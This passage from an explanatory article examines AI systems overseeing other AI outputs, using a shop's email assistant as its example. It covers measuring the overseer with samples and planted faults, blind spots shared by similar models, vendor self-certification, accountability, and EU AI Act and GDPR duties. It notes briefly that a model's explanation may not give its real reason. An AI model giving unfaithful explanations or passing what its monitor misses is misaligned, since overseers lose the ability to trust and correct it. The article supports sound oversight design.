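A random sample of 100 drafts would contain about one of the 10 misses. Checking a sample therefore does little to protect individual customers, but it is useful for measuring the overseer if the sample is large enough. Suppose an employee reads 300 passed emails and finds no faults. As a rule of thumb, up to 3 / 300, or 1%, of all passed emails could still be bad. At that rate, about 9 of the 922 passed emails would be misses, and the overseer would be catching only 40 of 49 bad drafts, or 82%.

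Planted faults give a quicker estimate. If the shop plants 100 bad drafts and the overseer catches 80, the detection rate on drafts of that kind is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The shop can repeat the test whenever it changes the overseer. But people can plant only the faults they think of, and if they have written a bad rule, an overseer that follows it will pass the test.

| Type of error | Reviewing flags | Reviewing a random sample | Planting faults |
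|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable draft blocked | Reveals it | Reveals some | Only if the test includes acceptable drafts |
| Familiar fault missed | Doesn't reveal it | Reveals some, but few if faults are rare | Reveals it |
| Unfamiliar fault missed | Doesn't reveal it | Reveals it if the reader recognises it | Doesn't reveal it |
| Rule too strict | Often reveals it | Can reveal it | Doesn't reveal it |
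| Rule too lax | Doesn't reveal it | Can reveal it | Doesn't reveal it |

The shop could combine all three. An employee who read the 78 flagged drafts and 100 random passed ones would read 178 instead of 1,000, and could spend some of the time saved writing planted faults. The sample would be most useful if the employee didn't know which drafts the overseer had passed.

Some advocates of AI oversight see little value in sampling. Emre Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), he argues that people should set the rules and be accountable for the outcomes while AI does the monitoring. He dismisses the idea that a "sampled audit" could be real oversight of systems that change so fast. He is right that checking a weekly sample can't stop a failure that takes seconds. But the people accountable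 for the outcomes need some way to learn what the monitoring misses, and they can't learn that from the monitor's own alerts.

### Who checks the overseer?

A second AI system could check an AI overseer, but then someone has to check the second system. Adding more systems also helps only to the extent that they make different errors.

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, takes this argument further. It compares AI oversight to the credit ratings system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which firms paid for their own ratings. Similarly, a company could buy an AI system and its overseer from the same laboratory, then show a regulator the overseer's clean reports as proof of safety. The post offers no measurements, and its conclusion that governance can't solve the problem is too strong, because similar models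 share many errors but not all of them, so another layer will usually catch something.

The chain of checkers can end with a check that rests on facts no overseer had to judge. For example, the shop knows a planted fault is a fault because an employee put it there, and a bank record shows whether a refund arrived. People can also check a small part of the overseer's work even when they can't read everything the assistant writes.

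Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight means correcting individual outputs, systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases and redesigning the system, and compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. An AI overseer could do much of the real-time work at the shop while people handled the other two layers.

The people at the top can also be wrong. The shop could have two employees judge some of the same drafts separately and see how often they disagree. This wouldn't help with work that neither of them understands, such as a complicated supplier contract. For that, the shop would need an expert, or would have to wait and see how the contract turned out.

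### Accountability

The strongest objection to replacing human overseers entirely is that an AI overseer can't be held accountable for its decisions. A customer who loses money to a wrong decision may want an explanation, a new decision and compensation. A model can write an explanation, which may not give the real reason for its decision, and the shop can let a model reverse decisions. But a model has no money to pay compensation and no job or professional licence to lose.

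Accountability requires that identifiable people choose the overseer, set its rules, hear appeals and have the power to change or stop it. It doesn't require a person to read every email. When an employee makes a mistake, the shop usually pays for it, and it can pay for an AI overseer's mistakes too.

When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that it could become unclear which of the two people assigned to oversee it was responsible. The shop should therefore name one person who decides when to turn the AI overseer off.

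### What European law requires

Two European laws limit how far a company can replace people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. It would apply to software that ranks job applicants, but probably not to the shop's refund assistant.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people ("natural persons") can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to override its output and stop the system.

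These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

An AI overseer can't satisfy Article 14 by itself because it isn't a natural person. But it can help people comply, because the law doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a human overseer must be able to intervene in decisions but need not take part in every one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight that people set up in advance can also be compatible with Article 14.

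An AI overseer that flags doubtful cases to a trained person who can override its decisions could therefore plausibly comply. Writing a policy and then leaving the system alone is riskier. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that when agents take irreversible actions, people need ways to intervene in real time, such as a request for confirmation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that people can easily have the control over agents that Article 14 assumes. These interpretations remain untested because the duties haven't started.

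The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and an AI overseer can't replace either of them. The law makes some exceptions to this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers decisions, such as loan refusals, that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on such decisions, with exceptions such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented.

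If one AI system refuses a loan and a second approves the refusal, the decision is still solely automated, so the AI overseer doesn't exempt it from the ban on such decisions. Where the exception for contracts or consent applies, a company may let AI systems decide, but it must still give the applicant a way to contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

This may change, because the European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. However, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the European Parliament still had to agree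 its own position before final negotiations could begin.

### When a human signature means nothing

Supporters of AI oversight can reply that human approval often means nothing either. The Futurium post describes a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift, and calls this "human-as-shield". *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented.

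European law supports part of this reply. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. According to the paper, the Commission's draft guidelines also say that a company can't take its system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer who can't actually overturn the output.

However, an AI overseer doesn't become an adequate substitute under Article 14 just because the human overseer approves decisions without reading them. If a bank's employee approves 1,000 loan refusals a day this way, replacing that employee with a model may catch more mistakes, but applicants still have no person who can reconsider their case. The bank would do better to let the model check all 1,000 and give the employee enough time to reconsider the doubtful ones, a random sample and any that applicants dispute. It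 can test the employee's reviews the same way it tests the model's, by planting wrongful refusals and counting how many the employee overturns.
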